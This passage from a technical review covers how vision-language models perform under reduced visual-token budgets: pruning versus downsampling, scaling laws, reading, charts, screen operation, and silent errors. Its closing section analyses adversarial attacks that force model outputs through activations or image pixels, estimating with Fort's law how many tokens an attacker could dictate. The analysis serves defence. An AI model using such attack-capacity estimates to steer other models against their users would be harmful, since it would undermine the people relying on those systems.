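MMStar offers four options per question, so guessing gives about 25%. With 99% of visual tokens cut, downsampling scored 33.8, or 59% of the original 57.1. Subtracting 25 from both scores leaves 8.8 of 32.1 points, or 27%. PruMerge+ scored 25.7, which is 45% of the original score but only 2% after the same correction, so a model that ignored the image could have done about as well.

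Liao and colleagues also propose a filter to make such tests more demanding. They label the questions that Qwen2-VL answers correctly at full size "difficult" if the model fails on the downsampled image and "simple" if it succeeds. At the 75% cut, the four competing methods averaged 50–54% on the difficult questions and 85–87% on the simple ones. Liao and colleagues conclude that the elaborate methods are necessary for the difficult cases.

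The filter can't show that pruning is better than downsampling, because downsampling scores 0% on the difficult questions by definition. Any method that makes different mistakes will beat it, even guessing. A fair test would also collect the questions that pruning gets wrong and count how many downsampling gets right. The split does indicate that the methods lose different information, since pruning recovered about half of the answers lost to downsampling.

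### One per cent is not the same budget for every model

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *EFFIVLM-BENCH*, tested pruning on three models and 15 image benchmarks without retraining. With 1% of the tokens, the models kept the following share of their full performance:

| Model | Average tokens left | FastV | VisionZip | PruMerge+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 40 | 48% | 75% | 74% |
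| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8 | 51% | 70% | 69% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 15 | 47% | 55% | 56% |

The same percentage left LLaVA-OneVision with five times as many tokens as Qwen2-VL, so a percentage budget can't be carried over from one model to another. The summary score is a root mean square, which inflates results by giving extra weight to the benchmarks where a method does well. A plain average for LLaVA-OneVision would be about 72% for VisionZip and 41% for FastV.

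FastV scores low even though it lets the text tokens draw on the whole image in the early layers. Evidently, they don't receive enough information there to make up for the loss of image tokens later. VisionZip and PruMerge+ remove tokens at the encoder, where each token has already gathered information from other patches, and they merge some of the tokens they remove.

With 40% of the visual tokens, VisionZip kept 93% of the performance of all three models. But on the three benchmarks where Wang and colleagues compared individual predictions, only 81% matched the original model's. H2O, which lets the language model read all the visual tokens and then trims its cache, reached 95% agreement. It does not shorten the wait for the first word of the answer, whereas pruning to 1% of the tokens cut that wait by a factor of 3.2.

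### Down to four tokens, or one

Learned compression preserves performance much better than pruning when only a few tokens remain. Zhong and colleagues trained and tested several methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B under the same conditions. The table gives average raw retention over eight benchmarks. PruMerge and DivPrune select tokens, while TokenPacker, QueCC and Braco are learned compression methods.

| Tokens left of 576 | PruMerge | DivPrune | TokenPacker | QueCC | Braco |
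|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (23 times fewer) | 80.2% | 87.0% | 94.2% | – | 95.2% |
| 16 (36 times) | 76.2% | 83.2% | 93.7% | 93.9% | 94.0% |
| 9 (64 times) | 70.7% | 78.5% | 91.4% | 93.1% | 93.2% |
| 4 (144 times) | 62.0% | 70.2% | 86.2% | 91.4% | 91.2% |

Braco cut the time from receiving the image to finishing the prompt from 67.3 milliseconds to 41.0 with 25 visual tokens. With 4 tokens the time was still 41.0 milliseconds, because nearly all the remaining work was in encoding the image and processing the text. Removing those 21 tokens also lowered the share of accuracy retained by four percentage points. Larger inputs leave more time to save. Starting from 2,880 visual tokens, Braco reduced the time from 261 to 44 milliseconds and kept 98.1% of the accuracy.

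Gao and colleagues went down to a single token. They also ran their fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B with no visual tokens, which makes it possible to calculate corrected retention, with the blind baseline subtracted from both scores:

| Benchmark | All tokens | One token | No image | Raw retention | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, Chinese | 81.5 | 80.4 | 35.1 | 99% | 98% |
| MMBench, English | 84.3 | 82.4 | 35.7 | 98% | 96% |
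| ScienceQA | 86.8 | 84.4 | 67.4 | 97% | 88% |
| MME (points) | 2088 | 1838 | 860 | 88% | 80% |
| SEED-Bench | 76.8 | 68.1 | 36.8 | 89% | 78% |
| Q-Bench | 60.6 | 53.7 | 47.5 | 89% | 47% |

The average falls from 93% to 81%, which is still high for one token. The weakest result is on Q-Bench, which tests low-level properties of an image such as sharpness. None of the six benchmarks is devoted to reading text.

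ETC's lead over some of its rivals means little. In the same test, the model scored lower with QueCC's single token than with no image on all six benchmarks. Lost information can't explain that, so QueCC probably had not been trained properly on this model. VoCo, an earlier method with the same kind of attention mask, is a fairer comparison and kept 87% before correction.

A single token can do so much partly because it can hold a lot of data. The language model caches results for each token at every layer, and deleting 1,023 of 1,024 visual tokens shrank the cache by 213 megabytes, or about 1.7 million bits per token. That is 17 times the size of the photograph compressed to 0.1 bits per pixel in the earlier example, so limiting the input to one token does not guarantee that it contains little information.

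### One token and a larger language model

If a few tokens are nearly enough, the computation they save could be used to run a larger language model. VisionZip reported that, with fewer tokens, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT was both faster and more accurate than the 7-billion version. *Inference Optimal VLMs Need Fewer Visual Tokens and More Parameters* (Li, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) concluded that for visual reasoning, the best use of a fixed amount of computation is often to run the largest language model that fits and give it a single visual token.

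They trained models with language backbones of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and compressed the 576 visual tokens to as few as one. To the average error on nine benchmarks they fitted the formula

error = D + (A/N^α) · (B/V^β),

where N is the number of parameters, V the number of visual tokens, and D the error that neither can remove. The fit gave α = 0.077 and β = 0.015. Halving the language model therefore raises the removable error by about 5.5%, while halving the tokens raises it by about 1%. If the question is always the same, the system can process it in advance, and either step saves half the computation. It then pays to keep trading tokens for parameters until one token is left.

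A new question of Q tokens changes the answer, because the cost is proportional to N(Q + V). For a fixed cost, the removable error is then proportional to (Q + V)^α / V^β, which is lowest at

V = βQ/(α − β).

For a 50-token question, this gives an optimum of about 12 visual tokens. Li and colleagues report an optimum of around 16, the nearest number they tested. The result also depends on the compressor. Fitting the formula to PruMerge gave β = 0.041, which would move the optimum to about 57 tokens.

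Reading text was an exception from the start. On DocVQA and TextVQA, α (for parameters) was 0.029 and β (for visual tokens) was 0.048. Because β is larger than α, replacing parameters with visual tokens keeps reducing the error, so the best choice is to use as many visual tokens as possible.

Models' accuracy without images weakens the main claim. The nine benchmarks include AI2D, MMMU and ScienceQA, where models can answer many questions from the text alone. A larger language model does better on such questions whether or not it receives an image, so part of its advantage in the formula doesn't come from vision. Li and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5 with no visual tokens, and those scores can be used to correct the results for QueCC, their own compressor. With one token, the correction lowers QueCC's retention from 86% to 65% on GQA and from 80% to 31% on TextVQA. On VizWiz, a set of questions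 from blind people about their own photos, QueCC scored 44.1 with one token, while LLaVA-1.5 scored 44.4 without an image.

The correction for TextVQA is rougher than the others. Its no-image score was 41.7%, compared with 9% in Ahmed and colleagues' test. LLaVA's usual prompt for this benchmark includes words that text-recognition software found in the picture, which probably explains the gap.

The compute estimate leaves out the vision encoder and the compressor. QueCC has to process the question before it can compress the image. When Zhong and colleagues timed it at 16 tokens, the whole process took 63.2 milliseconds, only 6% less than with all 576 tokens. A bigger language model also doesn't make up for missing tokens unless it has been trained to work without them. In Wang and colleagues' tests at the 1% budget, InternVL2.5-38B scored lower with VisionZip than the much smaller Qwen2-VL-7B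 on OCRBench, GQA and MMBench, although it had about twice as many tokens left.

Zhao and colleagues questioned the formula itself. Li and colleagues had assumed that the effects of model size and token count multiply, and had not tested an alternative. Zhao and colleagues fitted several forms to 26 InternVL and Qwen-VL models at image sizes from 224 pixels to 8K, and chose one in which the effects add:

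error = e + A/N^α + B/V^β,

where e is the error that remains at any scale. The multiplying form had a 53% larger squared error on the same data.

This changes the advice even where α is again larger than β. In the adding form, each resource reduces only its own part of the error. When α is high, the part due to model size shrinks quickly, after which more parameters achieve little and extra computation is better used on tokens. For the Qwen-VL models, the median exponents were 0.59 for size (α) and 0.17 for tokens (β). Under Zhao and colleagues' allocation rule, these values imply that a tenfold increase in computation should go into a language model about 1.9 times as large and about 9 times as many visual tokens.

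For InternVL, the same rule favours a larger language model, but the evidence is weak. InternVL's token count hardly changes with image size, and in nine of twelve fits the token exponent reached the upper limit of the search, so the data can't show how much adding tokens would help.

The two studies tested different conditions. Li and colleagues compressed images of 336 by 336 pixels, while Zhao and colleagues used benchmarks built from high-resolution images, and their Qwen-VL runs used at least 37 tokens. One token may still be the best choice for a fixed question about large objects, but using one as a general rule would hurt performance substantially. When Zhao and colleagues used their fitted formula to choose among available configurations, the choice was on average 0.76 points worse than the best one the budget allowed. Choices made by three simple rules, one of which was always to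 take the largest language model, were between 4.1 and 7.6 points worse.

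## Which jobs fail first

Reading text suffers earlier than recognising what a photo shows, under every kind of input budget. A job fails when the budget removes the smallest detail the answer depends on and the context cannot supply it. People easily read a smudged "brea_fast" because only one letter completes an English word. But a smudged digit in an account number could be any of ten, and the rest of the page does not help identify it.

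*Native Visual Understanding* (Niu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares low input resolution to mild short-sightedness, where a person without glasses can still pick things up but can't read a distant blackboard. It sorts benchmarks in the same way, by whether they need fine detail. When the researchers raised the input resolution of their own model, scores rose clearly on benchmarks such as TextVQA, DocVQA and ChartQA, and hardly moved on others such as POPE and MMBench. This result is weaker support for the distinction than it looks, because the researchers had sorted the benchmarks partly by their sensitivity to resolution.

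### How much text a visual token can hold

A page of dense text is a good test of the limit because it contains thousands of small details that matter. Zhuang, Liang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-OCR this way in *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026). DeepSeek-OCR is an open model designed to store text as pictures, because a page can take fewer visual tokens than text tokens. It uses 64 visual tokens for an image 512 pixels wide, 100 for 640 pixels, 256 for 1024 and 400 for 1280.

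Researchers rendered longer and longer texts at each size and scored the transcripts by edit distance, here the share of characters that must be inserted, deleted or changed to correct them. Errors grew in three phases. In the stable phase, the transcripts were almost perfect. In the instability phase, pages of the same length could come out clean or badly wrong. In the collapse phase, which began past a point they call the Hard Wall, edit distance jumped above 0.6.

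The instability comes from where the letters fall on the patch grid. Zhuang and colleagues shrank each image by 16 pixels, the width of a patch, and moved it across the canvas in steps of 2 pixels. For nearly all the bad pages in the instability phase, some position brought the edit distance below 0.05, so the information was still present. In the collapse phase, no position helped. The researchers found the best position by checking each transcript against the correct text, which a user doesn't have, so an assistant couldn't find it this way.

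The collapse might have happened only because the letters became too small, since a longer text has to shrink more to fit. To check, the researchers pasted texts of under 5,000 characters and texts of over 15,000 onto canvases of the same size, with letters of equal size. The short texts were still transcribed better, and they conclude that the long ones had exceeded the capacity of the tokens. That conclusion goes a little too far, because at equal letter size, each token that covers text covers as many letters in a short text as in a long one. The long texts also require a much longer transcript, which the language model may fail to write.

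Their formula combines two quantities into a difficulty score Z:

Z = w₀ + 2.91 log V + 5.53 log G,

where G is the number of characters per visual token, V is the number of text lines within the height of one patch, and w₀ is a constant for each resolution. The probability of collapse is 1/(1 + e^(−Z)). The expected edit distance is 0.03 for a page that the model can read and 0.79 for one that has collapsed, weighted by that probability. It passes 0.1, the end of the stable phase, at Z = −2.3, and 0.7, the start of collapse, at Z = 2.0.

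Zhuang and colleagues calculate that, with V fixed, the instability phase spans a factor of e^(4.3/5.53), or about 2.2, in text length. On a page of fixed size and layout, V grows with the square root of the text length, so the factor is e^(4.3/6.985), or about 1.85. Doubling the text on a page at the edge of the stable phase is therefore enough to cause collapse, so a budget that works on typical pages can fail completely on the densest ones.

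The formula is less useful for predicting where the wall lies. With the printed constants and ordinary line spacing, the stable phase at 1024 pixels would last until roughly 280,000 characters, but the long texts in the experiment failed at a small fraction of that length. The constants must be in other units or contain an error. For InternVL3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, the researchers kept the two exponents and refitted w₀, and the curves matched the transitions well. Anyone using the formula has to do the same for their own model.

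### How much of the reading is guessing

Zhuang and colleagues shuffled blocks of text to keep the model from predicting what came next. But each block from their main source, *Pride and Prejudice*, was a quarter of a chapter, so almost every sentence stayed intact. Their results therefore apply to ordinary English, which a language model can partly complete by itself.

In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) gradually removed the help that models get from predictable wording. They rendered 112 pages of 600 to 2,500 text tokens each, first with the original wording and then with various kinds of nonsense, and measured how precisely DeepSeek-OCR transcribed them.

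| Text on the page | 64 visual tokens | 100 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Key words replaced by absurd ones | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Letters shuffled in a tenth of the words | 76.7% | 86.6% | 94.0% |
| Random letters throughout | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

With 256 tokens, absurd wording made almost no difference. With 64, it lowered the score by 11 points, and random letters lowered it by 68. The model relies more on the usual patterns of English when it has fewer tokens.

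Liang and colleagues go further and attribute most of the accuracy at high compression to "linguistic hallucination". The 20% accuracy on random text does not measure how much the model gets from the image, though. A language model with no image could not transcribe a page, so the 88% on ordinary English comes from combining faint visual evidence with knowledge of the language, as people do when they read bad handwriting. Random strings in mixed case are also unusually hard, because a capital and a small "o" differ only in size.

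A tight budget is only one cause of failure. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 98.1% on ordinary text to 46.9% on random text, and the 72-billion-parameter version from 98.7% to 56.8%. PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional text-recognition system that separates recognising characters from interpreting language, fell only from 94.4% to 89.5%, so the random letters were legible in the original images. An assistant that has to copy serial numbers or passwords may need a different kind of text recognition as well as a larger budget.

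### Reading and answering can fail separately

*Fico* (Tu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, rendered as images in seven variants of sharpness and density. The models had to transcribe the text, find a planted fact or answer questions. Performance dropped sharply on denser or lower-resolution images, but question answering held up comparatively well. Tu and colleagues explain that low-level detail disappears before meaning does. Similarly, a reader who misses some words of an article can usually still say what it is about. Doing well on one of the three tasks was a weak predictor of doing well on the other two, so a transcription score is a poor substitute for testing the actual job.

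Models can fail at questions that require inference even when the text is easy to read. *VTCBench* rendered text as images at two text tokens per visual token. With 1,000 text tokens, Qwen3-VL-8B found planted facts 95% of the time. When the question shared almost no words with the sentence that answered it, accuracy was 23%, compared with 94% for the text-only Qwen3-8B on plain text. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96% on such questions at nearly the same compression, so the images contained the answer. A larger visual token budget would probably not have helped the Qwen model much.

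DeepSeek-OCR had a similar failure, but the evidence suggests that compression wasn't the cause. The model answered about 20% of four-option questions correctly from page images and only 27.7% from the plain text, so it was bad at answering them in either form. Liang and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the image result that compression destroys the meaning.

When text is shown to a model as an image, letter size matters as much as the number of tokens. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) compared questions given as plain text with the same questions rendered as images, and larger fonts nearly closed the performance gap. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Tokens*, a guide for developers who want to save money by rendering text as images, reports that the method uses three to four times fewer tokens, but that the loss of accuracy in question answering is severe and varies across models.

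### Documents, charts and tables

Retraining a model to use fewer tokens helps with some of these jobs but not others. *FCoT-VL* (2025) cut the visual tokens of InternVL2 by 50% and 75% and retrained it. The average score rose slightly, with gains on OCRBench, science diagrams and maths questions. Scores still fell on DocVQA and InfoVQA, whose documents and infographics contain a lot of small print. The extra training may have raised scores for reasons unrelated to the token cut, so the losses are better evidence of the cut's effect than the gains.

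Charts and tables depend on small marks that can't be inferred from the rest of the image. A word missing one letter is usually still readable, but a bar chart without its axis labels no longer shows its values. In Liao and colleagues' downsampling test, most of the ChartQA score was lost when each side of the image shrank from a half to a third of its original length.

*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) compared charts and documents under other kinds of damage. It tested 18 systems on 812 images, applying blur, distortion, snow and misaligned colours at three strengths each. In its worst condition, the average system kept 83% of its accuracy on documents, receipts, scene text and similar images, but only 68% on charts, tables and geometry diagrams. Averaging the published scores over all fifteen conditions narrows the gap to 94% against 91%. Charts therefore seem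 vulnerable to particular kinds of damage rather than to damage in general.

Misaligned colours were one of the worst distortions. Shifting the red, green and blue parts of the image by up to 5 pixels made several models lose over 40% of their accuracy on charts and similar images. A thin red line on white can split into a magenta line and a yellow one, and neither matches the legend. Compressing an image to fit a data limit can cause a milder version of this problem, since JPEG usually stores colour at half the resolution of brightness.

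None of the five kinds of damage is an input budget, but pixelation, which Cheng and colleagues tested in a pilot study, comes close. It shrinks an image and enlarges it again, and it lowered accuracy by 46% on average, the most of the 18 candidates. Lower contrast lowered accuracy by only 4% and changes in brightness by 6%, although the researchers had adjusted all the candidates to look about equally different from the original. They left pixelation out of the final benchmark because it made characters unrecognisable, but that is the main finding for someone choosing a resolution.

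Models that were more accurate on clean images were not always more accurate in harder conditions. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 78% on clean charts, tables and diagrams, compared with 72% for Gemini 3 Flash. In their worst conditions, Qwen fell to about 49% and Gemini to about 62%.

### Crowded scenes and counting

Counting requires the model to tell every object apart from its neighbours, so it should be sensitive to lost detail. Gavrikov, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *VisualOverload*, wrote 2,720 questions about 150 high-resolution scans of paintings full of people, animals and objects. They also ran three models without the images. The results for InternVL3-38B were:

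| Task | No image | With image | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall scene | 24.2% | 92.2% | 68 points |
| Activities | 30.0% | 76.7% | 47 |
| Reading text | 0.8% | 45.8% | 45 |
| Colours of objects | 34.9% | 78.5% | 44 |
| Reasoning | 36.6% | 69.8% | 33 |
| Counting | 15.6% | 35.4% | 20 |

The best of the 37 models tested got only 41.7% of the counting questions right. These models, which are now old, were mostly right about small numbers but tended to underestimate large ones. They were often far off, so accepting answers within 10% of the correct number raised average accuracy by just 1.6 points.

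Gavrikov and colleagues shrank the paintings in steps from about 8 million pixels to 640 by 480 and tested several InternVL3 models on them. Resolution strongly affected how well the models read text, but hardly affected how well they answered questions about the overall scene. Performance on counting and the other tasks typically improved up to about 1920 by 1080 pixels and then levelled off. This doesn't show that 1920 by 1080 is enough, because InternVL3 is limited to twelve tiles, or 2.4 million pixels, and so shrank the larger versions before processing them.

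Assistants count poorly at any input budget, and the resolution test can't show how much their counting would improve with more pixels. An engineer who finds that an assistant miscounts objects in small images should first check whether it can count them correctly in large ones.

### Operating a screen

An assistant that operates a computer has to find a control and return its position. Knowing that menus are usually at the top gives only limited help. *GUI-Libra* (2026) describes the two benchmarks that most developers use, which count an answer as right if the click lands inside the target's box. ScreenSpot-V2 has 1,269 tasks on ordinary screens, most of them below 2560 by 1440 pixels. ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,555 tasks on screens of up to 5120 by 2880 pixels, with smaller, more densely packed targets.

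The 27-billion-parameter model in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) scored 97.5% on the ordinary screens and 76.6% on the dense ones. The dense screens have smaller targets but also show more difficult professional software, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of resolution. Zooming in on the same screens is a better test. In the *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025), zooming in raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 67.9% to 73.5%. *RankGround* (2026) uses a small model to choose a promising region and sends only that region to the large one. The method improved average accuracy by 5.5% over the next-best method and ran 1.4 times as fast.

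Shrinking a screenshot causes two problems, according to *PixelOne* (2026). It removes the detail that distinguishes small controls, and models that divide the screen into a fixed number of positions click less precisely as the screen gets larger. Claude, for example, roughly halves the width of a 5120-pixel screenshot, so a 16-pixel icon becomes 8 pixels wide. The model has to recognise the icon at that size and click within 4 pixels of its centre.

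Discarding tokens can also lower accuracy, even though much of a screen is empty. When *AQuaUI* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-7B with the token selection method from ShowUI, an earlier screen-operating model, accuracy on one benchmark fell from 39.6% to 28.7%. The model kept 83% of its accuracy on Linux screens but only 56% on macOS screens. Tests of token selection therefore need to run on the operating system that the assistant will use.

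### Medical images and short clips

Medical images are hard to place in the order because the deciding detail varies so much in size. An enlarged heart remains visible in a thumbnail of a chest X-ray, while a hairline fracture may be only a pixel or two wide at full size. A single resolution limit for all medical images would therefore have no good basis. Common benchmarks could easily miss the loss of fine detail. In Ahmed and colleagues' runs, the image added only 13 points on chest X-rays, so shrinking it could remove most of what it contributes and still lower the score only a little.

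With video, the number of frames also limits what a model can detect. If software takes n evenly spaced frames from a video of T seconds, the chance that one of them shows an event lasting d seconds is nd/T, provided d is shorter than the gap between frames. With 8 frames from a ten-minute video, the gap is 75 seconds and a three-second event has a 4% chance of appearing. Sharper frames don't change this. One frame may be enough to tell that the video shows a kitchen, but telling whether the cook added salt can require a moment that falls between frames.

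### Jobs that need very little

Detecting whether an object is present and recognizing the general nature of a scene are among the last jobs to fail. When Liao and colleagues shrank each side of the images tenfold, Qwen2-VL-7B kept 59% of its margin over the 50 points that guessing would score on POPE. The result depends on the object's size in the picture, and a model would fail much earlier on a question about a wasp on a distant window.

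Some robot control also needs surprisingly little detail. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to move a simulated robot arm on a tabletop, with a separate version for each image size. They counted how many of five consecutive tasks the robot completed, averaged over 1,000 sequences.

| Model | 224 × 224 | 512 × 512 | 768 × 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.86 | 3.83 | 3.84 |
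| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.06 | 4.06 | 4.00 |

Under Qwen2.5-VL's usual rules, the smallest image size gives 64 visual tokens and the largest about 730, so an elevenfold increase in tokens brought no improvement. With the vision encoder frozen during training, results were slightly worse with larger images. However, the objects were large and the camera never moved. If the simulator's own frames were small, the larger settings would only have enlarged the same pixels, so they could not have helped. A robot that has to thread a needle or read a label would need a separate test.

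### The order of fragility

The table lists the jobs roughly from most to least fragile. The studies used different models and units, so neighbouring rows could easily change places.

| Job | Detail that decides the answer | Budget at which it fails | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying codes or random strings | every single character | 62% correct at 256 tokens per page, 20% at 64 | Liang and colleagues |
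| Transcribing dense prose | letters, with help from context | at 64 tokens: 99% correct for 600–700 text tokens, 74% for 1,200–1,300 | Liang and colleagues |
| Reading charts | labels, thin lines, legend colours | between a half and a third of each side | Liao and colleagues |
| Clicking small controls | a small icon and its exact position | already weak on whole 5120-pixel screens; zooming adds 6 points | *MAI-UI Technical Report* |
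| Counting in crowds | the outline of every object | below 42% even with the largest images | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| Noticing a brief event in a video | one moment | when the gap between frames exceeds the event | calculation above |
| Medical diagnosis | from a whole organ to a hairline crack | no single figure | – |
| Detecting an object | its rough shape | 59% of the image's contribution left at a tenth of each side | Liao and colleagues |
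| Naming the scene | overall layout and colour | no clear loss down to 640 × 480 | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| Moving large objects in simulation | their position | no loss at 224 × 224 | *VLM4VLA*, Zhang and colleagues |

### Failures that show and failures that don't

Users can tell that something went wrong when they get a refusal, a blank answer or a garbled transcript, but not when they get a plausible wrong digit. Silent errors like this can appear at a milder overload than the obvious ones, as an example from Liang and colleagues shows. They rendered longer and longer versions of a story and had DeepSeek-OCR transcribe them with 256 tokens.

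- At 2,500 text tokens, the opening was almost perfect, but the character Lin Mian had become Lin Man and Xingfu Road had become Yingxiu Road.
- At 3,000, it began with an invented sentence about the growth of the internet, and the road was now Kingfisher Road.
- At 3,500 and 4,000, the model repeated the same phrases in a loop.
- From 8,500 on, it produced only HTML tags.

A token budget slightly too small for the job can do more harm than one that is far too small. Anyone would notice the loops and the tags, but the wrong road name at 2,500 tokens is easy to miss because everything around it is right.

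The knowledge of language that helps a model read blurred prose also produces silent errors. DeepSeek-OCR turned the scrambled "ayreadl" into "already" and "eepetadr" into "expected". Gavrikov and colleagues saw models change "accidunt" in a painting to "accident". Such corrections are harmless or even welcome in a summary, but not in proofreading or copying an unusual surname. *VISTA-Bench* found these substitutions more likely when the image contained only text, since a photo or diagram next to the words gives the model something to check them against.

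High average accuracy can be misleading when a model reads numbers. If it reads each digit correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets a ten-digit account number entirely right about 90% of the time. At 97% per digit, that falls to about 74%, and the misread numbers don't look odd.

Failures in other jobs are easier to notice, but not always soon enough to prevent harm. In the counting test, some models replied that there were too many objects to count, while others gave a number that was far too low. A misplaced click usually shows on the next screen, but if the assistant clicked "Send" by mistake, the message has already gone out.

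The pixel-shift experiment suggests a way to expose some silent reading errors. In the instability phase, errors depend on where the letters fall on the patch grid, so an assistant could read the page twice, with the image moved by a few pixels the second time, and flag any differences. Zhuang and colleagues did not test remedies, and this one would miss any error the language model makes in both readings.

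## Why fewer input bits might limit an attacker

The results so far concern how much input a job needs. If an attack needs more than that, a budget set between the two amounts would let the assistant do the job and keep the attack out. In symbols, a budget of B bits protects the assistant if

N(job) ≤ B < N(attack),

where N(job) is the number of input bits the job needs and N(attack) the number the attack needs. The gap between them is the safety margin. If N(attack) is the smaller number, no budget can work, because any B that is large enough for the job is also large enough for the attack.

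Some attacks require a minimum number of input bits. An image of B bits can lead a given model with a given prompt to at most 2^B different answers. Suppose an attacker wants the assistant to send money to a particular 16-digit account number that appears nowhere else. There are 10^16 such numbers, or about 2^53, so the image has to supply about 53 bits. With a budget of 43 bits, the attacker could reach only about one account in a thousand. No attack can avoid this limit, but it is far too low to be useful as a defense. Three raw pixels hold 72 bits, and the tightest budgets under which assistants still did useful work were thousands of bits.

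Counting bits gives no useful minimum for attacks that don't need to bring in specific data. If the assistant only answers "approve" or "reject", the attacker has to determine only one bit, and one input bit could in principle be enough. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) mentions attacks that changed an image classifier's answer by altering one pixel. In a 64 by 64 image, specifying the pixel takes 12 bits and specifying its new colour takes 24, for a total of 36. Limiting input bits therefore provides a useful safety margin only if attackers have to control many input bits for each output bit they determine, which is an empirical claim.

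### Fort's law

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured this ratio on small language models. The attack changed the vectors that the model computes from the first few tokens of a random text, but not the text itself. An optimiser used the model's gradients to adjust these vectors for 300 steps, trying to make the model continue with an exact, randomly chosen sequence of t tokens. Longer sequences were harder to force, and Fort defined the maximum length as the one at which half the attacks succeeded.

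The law comes from counting bits on both sides. If the attacker controls a fraction f of the numbers in a vectors, and each vector has d numbers of p bits, the attacker controls f·a·d·p input bits. Each output token is a choice from a vocabulary of V tokens, which takes log₂V bits. If the same change has to work on n different texts at once, each with its own target, the attacker has to determine n·t·log₂V output bits. Let χ, the attack resistance, be the number of input bits needed to determine one output bit. Then

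f·a·d·p = χ · n·t·log₂V,

and solving for t gives

t = κfa/n, where κ = dp/(χ log₂V).

The attack multiplier κ is the number of output tokens that an attacker can dictate by fully controlling one vector. Fort measured κ at about 128 for Pythia-1.4B. In that model, a vector has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits, and an output token takes 15.6 bits. The attacker therefore uses 32,768/(128 × 15.6), or about 16, bits of the vector for each bit of output, a ratio called χ.

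The measurements fit the law's linear form well. When Fort varied a, f and n in twelve combinations, the maximum length depended only on fa/n. Across five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, χ stayed between 15 and 25. Three other models had values of 27, 29 and 49.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) provide an independent check in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, a later experiment on compressing text. They kept the language model fixed and trained one extra input vector until the model could reproduce a chosen text from it. This task is nearly the same as Fort's, although they were not studying attacks. Applying Fort's formula to their results for random words gives the resistances in the table.

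| Model | Numbers per vector | Tokens one vector can dictate | χ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 22 | Fort |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 | Fort |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 139 | 15 | Kuratov and colleagues |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 49 | Fort |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 316 | 6 | Kuratov and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 792 | 5 | Kuratov and colleagues |

The two studies agree closely on Pythia-1.4B, even though Kuratov and colleagues let the optimiser run for up to 5,000 steps. The Llama models are much easier to control. Llama-3.2-1B has vectors of the same size as Pythia-1.4B, but one vector can make it produce more than twice as many tokens. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that better pretraining lets a model use more of a vector's capacity. If so, χ will tend to fall as models improve, and a budget that was safe for one model could be unsafe for its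 successor. One vector made Llama-3.1-8B reproduce 1,568 tokens of ordinary prose, which would put χ at 2.5, but the model could have predicted many of those words without the vector.

Fort also tested a much narrower input, text, which provides the best direct evidence for the safety-margin idea. In Pythia-70M, a vector has 8,192 bits, while a text token has 15.6, about 525 times fewer. When Fort attacked this model by replacing text tokens, it took about 8 input tokens to force one output token. A single vector could force 24 output tokens, so the attacker had about 200 times less control per position with text. Fort concludes that turning the input into tokens is, in a sense, a very powerful defence.

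Control fell by less than the number of bits did, though, because χ dropped from 22 to 8. Fort attributes this to the model being trained on tokens and not on arbitrary vectors, which makes it respond more to each bit of text. The same could happen with images, where a codec that removes bits the model hardly uses would reduce the attacker's control by less than it reduces the bit count.

### Applying the law to a small image

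Fort's experiments used no images, so the next calculation is an extrapolation. It assumes that a bit in a pixel is as useful to an attacker as a bit in one of Fort's vectors.

If an attacker needs χ = 20 input bits to control each output bit, and each output token carries 16 bits, then controlling one token takes 320 input bits. A raw 64 by 64 image holds 98,304 bits, so an attacker could use it to dictate 307 tokens, or a couple of paragraphs. The input would have to be smaller than 320 bits, or about 13 pixels (less than a 4 by 4 image), to keep the attacker from dictating even one token. With χ = 5, as in the Llama models, the attacker could dictate about 1,200 tokens with the 64 by 64 image and one token with four pixels.

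These figures assume that the attacker can choose every pixel freely, as someone who uploads their own picture can. An attacker who has to keep a photo looking normal has fewer options. If each colour value may change by at most 8 levels out of 255, a common limit in research on adversarial images, it can take 17 values, which gives log₂17, or 4.1 bits, instead of 8. If it may change by at most 1 level, it can take three values, which gives 1.6 bits. The table shows how many tokens the attacker could dictate in each case, again with χ = 20.

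| Image | Any pixels | Changes of up to 8 levels | Changes of up to 1 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 307 | 157 | 61 |
| 32 × 32 | 77 | 39 | 15 |
| 16 × 16 | 19 | 10 | 4 |
| 8 × 8 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 × 4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The last two columns probably overstate the attacker's control, because a bit count gives faint and strong changes equal weight. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) reports attacks on an image classifier that could change only a random fraction of the colour values. The success rate depended on that fraction multiplied by the largest permitted change, so halving the largest change reduced success as much as halving the number of values. But halving the largest change from 8 levels to 4 reduces the bit count by only 22%.

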